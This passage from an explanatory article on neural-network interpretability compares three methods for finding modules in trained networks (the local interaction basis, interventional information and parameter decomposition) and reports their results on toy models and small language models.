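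The method worked best on small networks. In an MLP trained on CIFAR-10, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A single direction in each layer carried nearly all the distinction between animals and vehicles. The researchers also trained five one-block transformers on modular addition. Such models represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good partition should separate the frequencies. The partition mostly did so in one model the researchers selected, after they adjusted a setting of the clustering algorithm, but the separation was less clear in the others.

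The results on language models were weaker. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but they could remove almost as many using plain principal components. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others they examined were hard to interpret. They found no evidence of modules in either of the two language models they tested. The comparison with principal components tests whether the new axes help, but not whether training made the model more modular than a random one.

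Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a 768-dimensional stream carries thousands of features, each active only occasionally, no choice of 768 axes can give every feature its own axis.

### Treating pieces of the parameters as parts

Parameter decomposition drops that assumption and looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into vectors, called parameter components, that must add up to the original. As few components as possible should be necessary on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

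They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons in several layers, but a single vector of weights could still represent it. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs for which the fact is relevant. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers. But each vector has as many entries as the network has parameters, so 10,000 vectors for OPT-125M would contain about 1.25 trillion numbers.

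To reduce the cost, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix separately into pieces of rank one:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. For an MLP matrix in OPT-125M, each piece therefore takes 3,840 numbers to specify instead of 2.4 million. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent more features than dimensions.

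A small network estimates each piece's importance $g_c$ on a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays unchanged and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The method then checks that the output stays the same. The researchers tested it only on toy models, where they already knew which pieces belonged together across layers.

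*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers and recovered the expected two-step mechanism by which attention heads continue a repeated pattern. It also notes that a head with no active pieces in its query and key matrices still runs, but attends equally to every available token. An unused piece of a query matrix is therefore not the same as an unused connection.

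*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model, the largest that this line of work had fully decomposed by 2026. Its main change was to replace some of the random multipliers with adversarial ones. An optimiser searches for the changes to supposedly unimportant pieces that do the most damage, and the method trains the pieces to withstand them.

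A definition should require the output to stay the same whether all or only some of the unneeded components are removed. Without this requirement, we could invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the right output by itself, then add one more so that the components sum to the original model. Each text would need only one component, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The requirement excludes this decomposition because leaving some of the other components in place would change the output.

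The researchers decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each token. Rotating the residual stream or rescaling a ReLU neuron turns each piece into another rank-one piece with the same effect, so the definition of importance meets the requirement that such rewrites leave it unchanged. Only the parts of the training loss that compare weights directly depend on the scale of the neurons.

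Other results give less support to the idea that unused pieces are separate from the rest. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the model's predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2. Some combinations of pieces with little or no importance can therefore change the predictions a great deal. The researchers argue that perfect robustness would be too strict a demand, because an adversary can add up tiny interferences from many inactive pieces, but they expect that better methods could achieve much more robustness than this.

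A few pieces of a model can be enough to produce a word without being isolated from the rest of the model. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and six pieces alone raise it to 0.895. But when an adversary chooses how much of the other pieces to leave in, the probability falls below 0.0005. A search that takes the adversary into account keeps 150 pieces.

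Editing individual pieces also had mixed results. In one prompt, removing two pieces cut the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing marks instead. The researchers also changed one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, a task they chose because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less disturbance elsewhere.

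The pieces are also not yet modules. The researchers provide a method for clustering them into larger components across layers, but they rarely used it. The method groups pieces that are important at the same token, so it can fail to group a query piece and a key piece that always work together from different positions. The decomposition shows which pieces the model needs to process a text, but it doesn't measure how strongly two groups of pieces interact.

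### How the candidates compare

The table shows how all three approaches do on the tests. Model sizes exclude embeddings, which make up more than half of the decomposed model's 67 million parameters.

| Test | Interventional information | Local interaction basis | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score after rewriting | Yes, if modules are groups of neurons | Yes, unless directions tie | Nearly |
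| Varying connections, any text length | Misses some products; no rule for tokens | Fixed size, but effects can cancel | Fixed pieces, with importance for each token |
| Modules that span layers | Unresolved | Yes | Yes, but clustering misses links between tokens |
| Null model | None | None; compared with principal components | None in the main comparisons, which use transcoders |
| Predicts separate alteration | Untested | Tested on edges, not modules | Partly, for single pieces |
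| Relative to a partition | Yes | Yes | No score for a partition |
| Hierarchical | Intended | Possible by adjusting the clustering | Possible by grouping pieces |
| Follows information flow | Yes | Yes, through gradients | Measures use, not exchange |
| Largest language model | None | 85 million parameters | 28 million parameters |

The approaches have different gaps, so researchers could try combining them. They could use pieces of the parameters as nodes and use interventions to measure how much changing one piece alters the effect of another. The missing null model would be easier to supply, since researchers could run the existing methods on untrained transformers.

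### If there are no modules to find

A search for modules may also fail because trained transformers don't have clearly separated modules. Braun and colleagues allow for this when they write of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Connections in living things can use up resources, and many researchers think this favours modularity. A transformer uses no extra resources when one block reads what another has written, so training may do little to keep its parts separate.

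One method's failure to find modules is weak evidence for this view. The local interaction basis found none in language models, but its creators attribute this to their assumption about features, and the method was unreliable even on toy transformers. Early experiments by the *Selection Theorems* group also suggested that one measure could find significant modularity in a network where another found none.

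Parameter decomposition gives some evidence that not everything in a model matters everywhere. If it did, the method would need nearly all of its pieces at every token, but it needs about 2%. However, the method achieves part of this sparsity by losing accuracy. Running the model with only those pieces raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also call a network modular if distinct parts do different things on different inputs, but parts that are rarely used can still depend heavily on each other when they are used.

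A definition can help settle whether transformers are modular only if it allows for the possibility that a network has no modules. Many clustering algorithms return as many clusters as the user requests, even if the network has no modules. If a measure detected both halves of the rotated two-part network and no modules in an untrained network, but scored a trained language model no higher than the untrained network, that would be good evidence that the language model has no modules of the kind the measure can detect. Researchers could also add connections between the two halves, a few at a time, to learn how much the halves can interact before the measure stops detecting them.
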